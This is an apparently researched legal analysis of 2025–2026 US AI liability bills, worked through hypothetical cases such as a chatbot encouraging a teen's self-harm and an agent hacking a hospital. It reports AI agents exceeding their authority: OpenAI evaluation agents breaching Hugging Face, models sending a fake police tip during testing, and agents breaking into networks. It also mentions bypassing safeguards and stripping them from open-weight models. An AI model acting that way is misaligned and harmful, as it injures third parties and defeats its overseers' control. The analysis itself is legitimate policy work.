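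A defendant could still argue that the alternative design rule covers both (a)(1) and (a)(4). The rule applies to allegations that a product is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design", and the words "unreasonably dangerous" appear in (a)(4) but not in (a)(1). If the court agreed with the defendant, a claimant challenging a design would have to propose an alternative under either ground. If it disagreed, she could avoid that burden by suing under (a)(1), but she would lose the inference and the automatic finding of a defect for violating a safety rule.

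The court would then need a test from another source. Many courts applying section 402A have asked whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test would favor the family in Case A, since few people expect a companion app to encourage a child to hurt himself.

The choice between an alternative design test and a consumer expectations test greatly affects what developers pay. Suppose the company in the design example had added the $15 million safeguard, and four users a year still suffered severe harm. Those harms cost $40 million, and preventing them would cost another $60 million. The company would probably owe nothing for them under an alternative design test, because it had made every change worth making, but it could owe the whole $40 million under a consumer expectations test. Strict liability with an alternative design requirement is therefore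 close to negligence in practice. Congress could settle the choice by defining "defective condition" in (a)(4) and adding a reference to (a)(4) in each rule that it wants to apply.

The words "sale or distribution" create another gap, because they may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, includes internal deployment and open-source release among the problems with the scope of product liability. The bill handles open-source release reasonably well, because publishing weights is distribution even if nobody pays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. If a model that no customer had ever used caused an injury in that way, its developer could argue that the model had never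 been sold or distributed. The gap is probably an oversight, since the bill's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use.

### Case B: a foreseeable crime

Strict liability is the most useful claim for the victims in Case B, who are strangers to the developer and may not be able to prove it was careless. They would have to show that the man's misuse was foreseeable, that the model was defective, and that the defect was a proximate cause of the deaths.

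Foreseeability should not be the main obstacle. Leading AI companies test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, and a company that ran this test would find it difficult to deny that it foresaw the danger. The developer could argue that the man's method was unforeseeable, for instance if he had spent months splitting his questions into harmless-looking pieces. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of misuse was foreseeable, not its exact details, so this argument would help only if his method was extraordinary.

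Proving a defect would be harder. Any model that can teach biology can also give a terrorist some useful information, so the families would need to identify something wrong with the model, such as a missing filter for weapons questions. They would have a strong case if the model had answered direct requests, and a much weaker one if it had resisted every known way of bypassing its safeguards and the terrorist had discovered a new one.

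Even then, the defect led to the deaths only through a deliberate crime. The bill does not define proximate cause, so a court would turn to older cases. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the Third Circuit rejected a claim against companies that made fertilizer ingredients used in the 1993 World Trade Center bomb. The Port Authority argued that the companies could have made their products harder to turn into explosives. The court found that the bombing was not reasonably foreseeable and that the bombers had substantially changed the products.

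The developer in Case B would rely on that decision, but both of the court's reasons are weaker here. The man used the model as the developer supplied it, and the developer had foreseen the type of crime he committed. Courts also accept that a crime does not always end a defendant's responsibility when the defendant's conduct was dangerous because of the risk of that crime. A filter for weapons questions exists to stop people like him, so it would be odd if his crime excused the developer for not having one.

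The families could therefore win, but they might not. LawAI, a legal research institute, had earlier told senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. The bill partly addresses this concern by referring to foreseeable misuse. Congress could go further by providing that a foreseeable crime does not by itself prevent a defect from being a proximate cause.

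### The sponsors' case and the objections

In the Senate Judiciary Committee announcement, Hawley said parents can sue a toymaker when a defective toy car breaks and injures their child, and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* praised the bill for placing responsibility on the companies that design AI products.

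The toy car is a good comparison for Case C, where an agent's actions shut down an emergency room. It fits Case A less well, because a toy car does not injure people through what it says. The main advantage of the sponsors' approach is that Congress does not have to predict which safeguards will work. Their summary emphasizes that the bill does not prescribe particular steps, so a developer could choose the cheapest effective design and change it as the technology changed.

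That flexibility conflicts with what at least one supporter expected from the bill. Bria AI, a company that endorsed it, said the bill's greatest value was in creating "clear, transparent standards for responsible development". The bill contains no such standards, so developers would learn what reasonable care requires only as courts decided cases. Several other endorsers had a direct interest in more lawsuits. The American Association for Justice represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project have represented families in chatbot cases. This interest does not make their arguments wrong, and the latter two groups know firsthand how hard it is to sue under existing law.

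Hyperdimensional warned that tort liability could bring the dynamism of American software to a "dramatic halt". This concern is serious because the Act covers almost every program and includes financial losses, so a forecasting tool used by thousands of businesses could produce many claims. Limiting the financial claims, or the types of software covered, would address it better than abandoning liability for physical injuries. The alternative design requirement also gives companies some protection, because a claimant who cannot suggest a better design will usually lose a careless design claim.

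Small companies have a narrower objection, that they cannot afford the precautions a large company can. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* replied that what is reasonable depends on circumstances, so courts would be unlikely to expect as much from a startup as from a large company. That answers the objection for claims based on reasonable care, but not for strict liability, under which a careful startup could owe as much as a careless large company for the same defect.

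The free-speech objection is strongest when the content of a conversation causes the harm. One of the bill's findings is that it sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress cannot settle a constitutional question with a finding. A court could follow *Garcia* and allow claims about age checks, crisis alerts or features that keep children talking. It would have more difficulty allowing a claim that a chatbot should not have expressed a certain idea, which resembles the claim against the mushroom encyclopedia.

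The AI LEAD Act would let someone libeled by a chatbot sue for reputational injury under the strict liability claim in (a)(4), which requires no fault. But the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without some degree of fault. A court would probably have to add a fault requirement or refuse to apply the clause in such cases. Removing reputational injury from (a)(4) would avoid the conflict, and victims could still sue for careless design.

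Bexis criticized another finding, that multiple teenagers had died "after being exploited" by a chatbot, because no court had yet held a company liable for such a death. The criticism is fair but limited. Each claimant would still have to prove a defect and causation, so the finding would not decide any family's case, and Congress does not need to wait for a verdict to legislate about a danger.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, supported making developers liable but argued that existing laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. Lawsuits like *Garcia* show that existing law can apply to some chatbots. However, a family that relies on it must first persuade a judge that software is a product, and courts in different states may disagree. The AI LEAD Act would settle that question, but its unclear definitions would create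 new disputes.

### The House draft of October 2026

At the end of September 2026, Hawley was still calling for product liability standards for AI developers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). By then, other members of Congress had taken up the idea in different forms. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from earlier that year, would have given both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

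Representative Trahan's draft, released on October 7, focused on agents. It is called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reported that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

The developer in Case C might have tested its agent thoroughly, limited its network access and monitored its work, yet the agent still broke into the hospital. Those safeguards could be a complete defense under the Hawley–Murphy hacking bill, but would not be under Trahan's draft.

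This approach addresses a problem Hawthorne raised in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, that negligence may be inadequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will injure third parties. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, on a related point about agents that do things that would be crimes if a person did them: "And yet no one could be liable under current law." The following month, Desai argued in *‘Strict liability’* that strict liability would move such risks from the public to the companies that hope to profit from the technology.

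Under (a)(4), the AI LEAD Act would make a developer liable even if it was not careless, but only for a defect. How much further the CLAIM Act would go depends on whether the hospital must prove a defect. If it must, the developer could argue that an occasional break-in is an unavoidable risk of a well-designed agent. If the hospital need only prove that the agent caused the damage, the developer would pay for all such accidents, as the owner of a tiger does when it escapes. The hospital would then not have to argue about alternative designs and expectations, but the developer would also pay for harms that no reasonable change could have prevented. Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft, so it had no bill number and members could still change the rule before introducing it.

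## Dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and users

Several parties often handle an AI system before it harms someone, so a liability law must also settle which of them pays. Stanciuc reported that in October 2026 it was still unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it was to blame for a rogue agent. The AI LEAD Act puts most of the loss on the developer. A deployer, meaning the person or company that uses the system or offers it to others, pays only if it changes or misuses the system, or if the claimant cannot collect from the developer.

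### When a deployer has to pay

Section 102 makes a deployer liable "as a developer" if it makes a substantial modification to a system. The U.S. Senate text defines such a modification as a deliberate change that the developer did not authorize or reasonably anticipate and that alters the system's purpose, function, design or intended use. A change that only reduces a risk does not count.

A deployer is also liable if it intentionally misuses the system and thereby causes the harm. A use the developer intended is never misuse. If the developer did not specify an intended use, the court infers one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product. In either situation the claimant probably still has to prove one of the four grounds of liability in section 101, since even a developer is not liable without that proof.

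The bill does not make a deployer liable for carelessness alone. A business that gave an AI agent its passwords and ignored security alerts for a week would not be liable under the bill unless it had also modified the agent or intentionally misused it. Anyone harmed could still sue under state negligence law, which the bill leaves in place. But supervision is often the last chance to prevent an accident, and only the deployer can provide it. The RISE Act gives the user's role more weight by protecting some developers of tools that professionals use.

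Section 302 applies to deployers that have done nothing covered by section 102. The court must dismiss such a deployer on request if the developer is a party to the case, is subject to the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment. If the developer is not in the case because it is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer can then seek reimbursement from the developer, including attorney fees.

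Many states have a similar rule that lets an innocent retailer out of a product liability case unless the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The AI LEAD Act extends this idea from sellers to users, which is a large step. A delivery company that buys a van with faulty brakes does not normally take over the manufacturer's liability when the manufacturer goes bankrupt.

### Who pays the hospital's $10 million

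Suppose the business in Case C is a hospital supplier, and its agent's break-in causes $10 million of damage. Suppose also that the court lets the hospital company sue and that the hospital proves the agent was defective.

If the supplier used the agent exactly as the developer sold it, and the developer can pay, the court dismisses the supplier and the developer owes $10 million.

Now suppose the supplier had retrained the agent to get past login pages that hid competitors' prices. Retraining does not always count as a substantial modification, because a developer that sells a retraining service has authorized some changes. This retraining probably does if the developer had no reason to expect it. If the retraining was the only cause of the break-in, the supplier owes the full $10 million and the developer is not strictly liable.

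If the original agent already tended to break into networks, both companies contributed to the harm. Suppose the jury attributes 70% of the harm to the supplier and 30% to the developer, but the supplier has only $2 million. Under ordinary joint and several liability, each company owes the whole loss, so the hospital can collect the shortfall from the developer. Under several liability, each owes only its own share. Section 302(c) mixes the two by making each company "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct".

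The word "portion" suggests separate shares, which would leave the hospital with $5 million. The hospital could argue that this reading gives the words "jointly and" no effect. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by deleting either "jointly and" or the reference to portions.

If the supplier never modified the agent but the developer is bankrupt, the supplier may owe the full $10 million, however carefully it supervised the agent. It can claim reimbursement from the developer, but if the developer's creditors receive 5 cents on the dollar, the supplier gets back $500,000.

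| Situation | Developer's final cost | Supplier's final cost | Hospital receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent, solvent developer | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Retraining was the only cause | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Shared fault; each owes only its share | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Shared fault; each owes the whole loss | $8 million | $2 million | $10 million |
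| Unmodified agent, bankrupt developer | $0.5 million | $9.5 million | $10 million |

The best argument for making the supplier liable when the developer goes bankrupt is that the supplier chose the developer and could have asked for proof of insurance, while the hospital had no choice. But this rule would steer businesses toward the richest developers, and a small supplier could go bankrupt too. Requiring developers to carry insurance would protect the hospital more reliably.

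The stand-in rule also has a gap, because it applies only if the developer "is not a party". If the hospital sues a developer that turns out to be nearly insolvent, the supplier cannot obtain a dismissal because the developer cannot pay, but the text does not clearly make the supplier liable either, because the developer is a party.

### Ordinary users and owners

The definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses an AI system for "personal or commercial use", so a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe is a deployer. This rarely matters while the developer is solvent. But if someone asks a startup's agent to find a cheap flight, the agent damages an airline's computers, and the startup becomes insolvent, that user could be held liable in the startup's place. Limiting this substitute liability to businesses would prevent this.

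The boy in Case A is also a deployer, which could prevent him from settling with the developer. Section 201 prohibits a developer's contract with a deployer from including language that "waives any right" related to harm under the Act. A settlement is a contract in which the injured person gives up the right to sue. Read literally, section 201 would make the boy's settlement unenforceable, so the developer would have little reason to offer one. A court would probably apply the ban only to contracts signed before the injury, but the text contains no such limit.

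The definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns" an AI system for their own use. A clinic that bought diagnostic software outright could therefore be strictly liable for a defect it had no part in creating. Under Section 102(c), a deployer "licensing" a product is not liable solely because it owns or uses the product, but the section does not mention outright purchases. The clinic's best argument is that the separate rules for deployers would have little purpose if every owner were a developer. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting "owns" from the definition.

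The company that runs the app in Case A is probably a developer too, because it designed and coded the app, and the app is itself an AI system. That helps the family, who can sue both companies without proving that the app company modified the underlying model. However, section 302(c) divides responsibility for harm only between a developer and a deployer, and the bill has no rule for dividing it between two developers.

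### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and retrain it. The bill protects a developer from strict liability for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification", but this would often not help the developer of an open-weight model. People commonly retrain such models to remove their safeguards. If the developer could reasonably anticipate this, the retraining may not count as a substantial modification, even if the model's license forbids it.

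Suppose the man in Case B had downloaded a model and removed its safeguards before asking about weapons. The developer would also struggle to show that removing them was the sole cause of the deaths, since the model's knowledge of biology came from the original training. The families would still have to prove that the model was defective when the developer released it, but they could argue that having safeguards anyone can remove in an afternoon is a defect.

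The same wording could help a company that strips the safeguards from a model and republishes it, because the change is not a substantial modification under section 102 if the original developer anticipated it. Claimants would then have to argue that the company "produces" a new AI system and is therefore a developer.

There is a good case for holding the original developer responsible if it knew that others would remove the safeguards. But the developer may earn nothing from the model and cannot monitor or recall the copies. The bill has no exception for free or noncommercial software, and its definition of a developer covers volunteers who write code for open models. It would be easy to justify exempting unpaid contributors, but not every open-weight release, because victims could then usually sue only the person who misused the model, who may have no money.

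Businesses that use open models would also take on a new risk. A business that runs a model unchanged may be held liable in place of the original developer if that developer has shut down, or is abroad and beyond the court's jurisdiction.

Sections 401 to 403 are meant to make foreign developers easier to sue. Before making an AI system available in the United States, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. The US Attorney General would publish a registry of these agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not appointed one, though the bill sets no fine. A developer that appoints an agent may still have no American assets to pay a judgment. The bill also does not treat the appointment as consent to the court's jurisdiction, so the developer could still contest jurisdiction.

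### Waivers, remedies and deadlines

Section 201's ban on waivers and unreasonable limits on liability also covers terms that rule out "any forum or procedure". This appears to include the arbitration clauses and class action waivers in many apps' terms of service. But the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce most arbitration agreements, and the Supreme Court expects Congress to be clear when making an exception. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Court required customers to arbitrate even though a consumer law referred to a right to sue and banned waivers. Section 201 is stronger than that law because it protects the choice of forum, but it does not mention arbitration.

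A developer could also try to shift the loss by contract, for example by requiring the supplier to reimburse it for any lawsuit over the agent. The developer would pay the hospital $10 million and then demand the same amount from the supplier, reversing the bill's division of responsibility. The supplier could argue that the clause is an unreasonable limit on liability, but the developer would answer that its liability to the hospital is unchanged. An express ban on such clauses would be safer.

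Suits under section 301 would go to federal district court. The section provides for compensation "on behalf of individuals", which is another reason to doubt that the hospital company could recover its own losses. A state attorney general might be able to help, because the section lets attorneys general seek other relief they consider appropriate. It also authorizes civil penalties but sets no amount or maximum.

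Claimants have four years to sue from the date they discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. This period does not run while a claimant is under 18. If the boy in Case A knew at 15 that the chatbot had caused his injuries, he could sue until he turned 22. Filing a suit also pauses the period until final judgment, which would help the hospital if it sued the supplier first and later found evidence against the developer.

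### Harm that happened before enactment

Section 501 applies the Act to every suit filed on or after enactment, even if the conduct and the harm came earlier. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, called this the bill's most notable potential shortcoming and said it raised fairness and due process concerns.

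Critics can object that liability for past releases is unfair, because a developer cannot go back and redesign a chatbot it released in 2023 or insure it at 2023 prices. Such liability also does little for the bill's stated goal of "incentivizing safety". Supporters can reply that state law already required developers to take reasonable care. That reply is good for claims over careless design and inadequate warnings, especially as the bill limits warning claims to risks that were foreseeable at the time. It is weaker for strict liability and purely financial losses, where the bill goes further than many states.

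A due process objection is harder to win in court. The Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that courts should not apply new liability to past conduct unless Congress clearly tells them to, which section 501 does. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Court upheld a law that made coal companies pay benefits to miners who had left the industry before Congress passed it. The Court accepted that those who profited from the miners' work could bear the cost of their illness, but said it would hesitate to justify the law by deterrence or blame. Defenders of section 501 should therefore emphasize compensation.

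The Constitution limits Congress's power to impose liability retroactively. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five justices refused to let Congress impose retiree health costs on a company that had left coal mining decades earlier, though they disagreed about the reason. Most AI cases would concern recent conduct by companies still in the business, so courts would probably uphold section 501 as applied to compensation. Civil penalties are more vulnerable to challenge because their purpose is to punish.

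Section 501 could also revive claims that have expired. Suppose a state gives injured people two years to sue, and a user who was hurt in January 2024 missed the deadline. If Congress passed the Act in mid-2027, she could bring a federal claim until January 2028. By then the developer might have deleted the records it would need to defend itself. Congress could reduce this unfairness by allowing only the reasonable care claims for past conduct.

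### Hawley's plan for rogue agents

In September 2026, Hawley proposed a different division of responsibility for AI agents, under which developers would be responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. According to Roll Call, he announced the plan the day before chairing a hearing on rogue agents, and said his bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

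The main example at the September 30 hearing was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing nonprofit METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and that roughly 700 took part in the breach (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so there was no separate deployer to share responsibility.

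Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators that reports of the incident would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), which includes his comparison, explains that a prosecution would be difficult because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not rely on that law as it stands.

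Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagreed. He told Johnson that after several incidents AI companies could no longer claim not to know what their agents might do. That knowledge is persuasive evidence of recklessness but weaker evidence of intent, because a company can know that agents sometimes hack without knowing that one is entering a particular hospital's network.

A Ninth Circuit ruling that summer treated a person, not the AI tool, as the one who accesses a computer under the hacking law. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, observed that the difficulty is identifying that person. In Case C it could be the supplier that sent the agent or the developer whose servers ran it, and neither meant to enter the hospital's network. The hacking law already lets some victims sue for damages, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent design of software. A bill that made developers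 liable for careless safeguards would need to change that exclusion.

Reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy had formally introduced the resulting bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham described it as introduced, but LaCasse reported only plans to introduce it, and Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced". The available descriptions of its standards come from news reports, so a formal bill could be worded differently.

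*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. The standard for developers resembles negligence and is easier for a claimant to meet than the reckless-design standard Hawley first described.

The operator standard is harder to interpret. If "recklessly" describes the agent, a court would have to decide whether software can be reckless. If it describes the operator, the supplier in Case C would be liable for leaving the agent running after seeing it probe other companies' networks. The AI LEAD Act would make that supplier liable only if it had modified or intentionally misused the agent, or was held liable in the developer's place.

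At the hearing, Hawley stated his principle more broadly, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". His bill would not go that far, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not pay. Ohm came closer to that principle by urging lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, according to Liu. LaCasse, who mentioned only serious injuries and deaths, reported that Ohm would apply strict liability to deployers as well as developers.

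In Case C, patients who were seriously injured because the emergency room's computers went down could recover under either account, but the hospital could recover its own $10 million only if the rule included critical infrastructure. The supplier could be strictly liable even though it had not changed the agent and the developer was solvent. That would give victims another company to collect from, but it would also make the supplier pay for a defect it might have had no way to find or fix.

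## Rights to sue over particular harms: personal data, deepfakes and children

The AI Agent Accountability Act deals only with hacking. Four other measures from 2025 are also narrow. One covers personal data, two cover sexual images, and one covers chatbots and children. Each ties a claim or penalty to one kind of conduct or injury. A woman who sues over a sexual deepfake has to show that it depicts her and she did not agree to it. The court does not have to decide how a careful company would have built the image generator, the kind of question that makes cases under the AI LEAD Act difficult.

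### The data bill's consent rule

On July 21, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025). It would create a federal tort for using, collecting, selling or otherwise exploiting a person's "covered data" without express, prior consent. The claimant would not have to prove carelessness or even knowledge, so this is a form of strict liability.

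The text names two AI activities, training a generative AI system and generating content that imitates someone's data or derives substantially from it, but the tort applies to anyone, whether or not they use AI. Covered data includes any information that can reasonably be linked to an individual, such as an IP address, a browsing history or a guess about her interests, as well as any copyrighted work she created. The text has no exception for journalism or public records. Read literally, it would require a newspaper to get a senator's consent before reporting how he voted, which the First Amendment would not allow.

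A person must consent to the specific use in advance, through a clear and informed act, and the company has to prove that they did. Consent is invalid if the company obtained it by deception or made it a condition of a service that does not reasonably need the data. A chatbot app could require an email address to open an account, but probably could not make users accept training on their messages. If other companies will receive the data, the notice must name each one outside the terms of service, and a link to a privacy policy is not enough.

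Developers would find these rules very hard to meet when training a model on text from the web, because they would have to find millions of writers and ask their permission first. The bill also goes further than copyright law. American authors must normally register a work before suing for infringement, and a developer can argue that its copying was fair use. The bill covers unregistered works and has no fair use defense, so a developer could win a copyright case and still owe damages under the bill for the same copying.

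### What each person could recover

Individuals could sue in federal or state court. They could also sue anyone who aided and abetted the misuse, such as a data broker that knowingly helped a developer. Blumenthal said that consumers needed their own legal tools, "not relying on government enforcement alone", according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025). The bill goes further and gives government agencies no enforcement role.

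A successful claimant would receive her actual loss, three times the defendant's profits from her data, or $1,000, whichever is greatest. She could also recover punitive damages and attorney fees, and obtain an injunction. The 2023 framework set no minimum award.

Suppose a developer trains a model on the posts of 2 million bloggers without asking them. A license would have cost $20 per blogger, and the developer made $100 million in profit from the posts.

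| Measure | Each blogger | All 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | $20 | $40 million |
| Three times the profits | $150 | $300 million |
| Statutory minimum | $1,000 | $2 billion |

Each blogger would receive the $1,000 minimum, and the developer would owe 20 times what it had earned from the posts, before any punitive damages. Damages based on profits would exceed this minimum only if the developer had made more than about $333 from each blogger's work. The bill awards the minimum to an "individual prevailing in a civil action", so a blogger with 500 posts would probably receive it once.

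An award this large might not survive an appeal. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a company owed $925 million for about 1.85 million robocalls at $500 each. The Ninth Circuit held that such a total could be disproportionate enough to violate due process, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether this one was. Bloggers who lost nothing might also be unable to sue in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people whose credit files contained a false alert could not sue if the company had never sent the alert to anyone, because they had suffered no concrete harm. The bill's option of suing in state court would help, because that federal limit does not apply there.

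The data bill deals with arbitration much more clearly than the AI LEAD Act does. It overrides the Federal Arbitration Act by name and voids any arbitration clause or class action waiver that a person accepted before the dispute arose. Without class actions, few bloggers would go to court over $1,000. A judge, not an arbitrator, would decide whether the rule applies. However, another sentence in the bill voids "any agreement" that waives or limits the right to sue, with no exception for agreements made after a dispute begins, so a court would have to read in an exception for settlements, as with the AI LEAD Act.

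The bill would set a minimum federal standard. The latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* is the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has enacted only one of the four measures, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Act criminalizes knowingly publishing a real or forged intimate image of an identifiable person online. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person depicted did not consent to publication and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The offense does not cover images of public concern or anything the person voluntarily exposed in public. The maximum prison term is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image can also be a crime.

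The law does not give victims a right to sue. A court must order a convicted offender to pay restitution, but victims can receive it only if prosecutors bring a case and win.

Within 48 hours of a valid request, platforms must also take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to set up a process for requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission announced the start of enforcement in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). A platform that removes an image in good faith is protected even if the image turns out to be lawful. No similar protection applies when a platform leaves a disputed image up, so a cautious platform will tend to remove lawful images too.

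Neither part targets the company whose model made the picture. The removal duty applies mainly to sites that host users' content, so an image generator that shows its output only to the person who requested it is probably exempt. A site that regularly publishes sexual images of people without their consent is covered even if users do not supply the images.

The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on February 13, 2025, and the House passed it on April 28 by 409 votes to 2. AI Law Wiki's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* describes the bill as one of the few areas of bipartisan consensus on AI regulation in that Congress.

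### The DEFIANCE Act

Durbin's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would add the missing right to sue. It builds on a 2022 law that lets people sue over real intimate images disclosed without their consent. Under the version the Senate passed, a person shown in a sexual deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly shared it, solicited and received it, or made or held it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that she did not consent, or recklessly disregarded this. Someone who made the image without meaning to share it could be liable if he also knew, or recklessly disregarded, that making it was likely to harm her.

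The image must be realistic enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, but labeling it as fake is no defense. Victims could claim either their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed $150,000 without proving any loss. The fixed amount would rise to $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Courts could also award punitive damages, order the defendant to delete the image and let victims sue under a pseudonym. Victims would have ten years to sue from discovering the violation or turning 18, whichever is later.

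The defendant would usually be the person who used an AI tool, not the company that developed it. A general-purpose image generator produces pictures automatically, and its developer rarely knows who appears in a particular one. The operator of an app designed to make fake nudes from photographs of people would find it harder to deny recklessness about consent. But the victim would still have to show that the operator "knowingly produced" her image, and the operator could argue that only the user did.

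This focus on individuals is also the bill's main practical weakness. According to its findings, victims may be unable to find out who made an image. If the culprit is a classmate with no savings, the victim may collect little of a $150,000 judgment.

Supporters nevertheless see the focus as an advantage. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy group, said the bill would pursue the people who make and spread the images without discouraging lawful speech, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks legislators' positions. OpenAI also told CNBC that the House should pass it. OpenAI probably risks little by supporting the bill, because its users would be more likely than the company to be sued.

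Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to an earlier version of the bill in June 2024, arguing that platforms making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. That risk seems small under the 2026 text. A platform would be liable only if it knowingly disclosed the image, and because the bill contains no exception to Section 230, a site hosting an image that a user posted could still claim immunity.

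The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026 (wtfvote.us, *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*), but the House had not voted on it by December 2 (Semblen). On November 17, Paris Hilton, who said more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her existed online, returned to the Capitol to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat who sponsors the House version, blamed the delay on her name being on the bill (DeFrank, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*, 2026).

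### The GUARD Act

As introduced by Hawley and five other senators on October 28, 2025, the GUARD Act would have required companies to verify the age of everyone who used a general-purpose chatbot, and asking for a birth date would not have been enough. Companies would have had to keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Every chatbot would have had to disclose that it was not human at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes thereafter.

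The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that this version could have applied to nearly every AI-powered chatbot or search tool. Hawley's 2026 substitute limits the age checks to AI companions, drops the 30-minute reminders and raises the maximum penalties from $100,000 to $250,000. It still bans AI companions for minors.

The substitute relies entirely on public enforcement. The US Attorney General could seek injunctions, restitution and civil penalties for each violation, while state attorneys general could seek only injunctions. The text does not specify whether violations are counted per child, per account or per conversation. If they were counted per child, a company that admitted 4,000 minors could owe up to $1 billion in civil penalties.

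In Case A, the company running the app would have had to keep the 15-year-old out. If it had only asked for his birth date, the Attorney General could sue and might obtain restitution for the family, but the family could not bring that case. They would have to rely on state law, as in the chatbot injury lawsuits already under way. If Congress had also passed the AI LEAD Act, they could use the violation to establish a defect.

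The bill would also create crimes, punishable by fines but not prison. The original offense covered a company that designed, developed or offered a chatbot despite knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide or self-injury. The substitute covers only a company that makes a chatbot publicly available, and the chatbot must solicit, induce or coerce minors to harm themselves. In Case A, the developer that supplied the underlying model to the app company would therefore probably escape prosecution, and prosecutors would have to prove that the chatbot's encouragement amounted to soliciting or inducing self-harm.

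ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that a complete ban ignores the difference in maturity between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old and takes the decision away from parents. This is a reasonable criticism of the ban, but it applies less to the criminal provisions, which punish conduct few parents would permit. EFF argues that the age checks still threaten privacy and online speech. Adults would also have to prove their age, often with identity documents or financial information, although the bill limits how much of this data companies can collect and how long they can keep it.

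The Senate bill made little progress after the Judiciary Committee's 22–0 vote in April 2026. Representatives Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a House version the same day, according to Foushee's office (2026). In September the Senate bill was still awaiting floor action, according to the advocacy page *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, and neither chamber had voted on it by early December.

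In June the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a separate children's online safety package, without the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

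### Why narrow claims are attractive

The table compares the four measures as they stood in early December 2026, using Hawley's substitute for the GUARD Act.

| Measure | Who is liable | Who enforces | Money for victims | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
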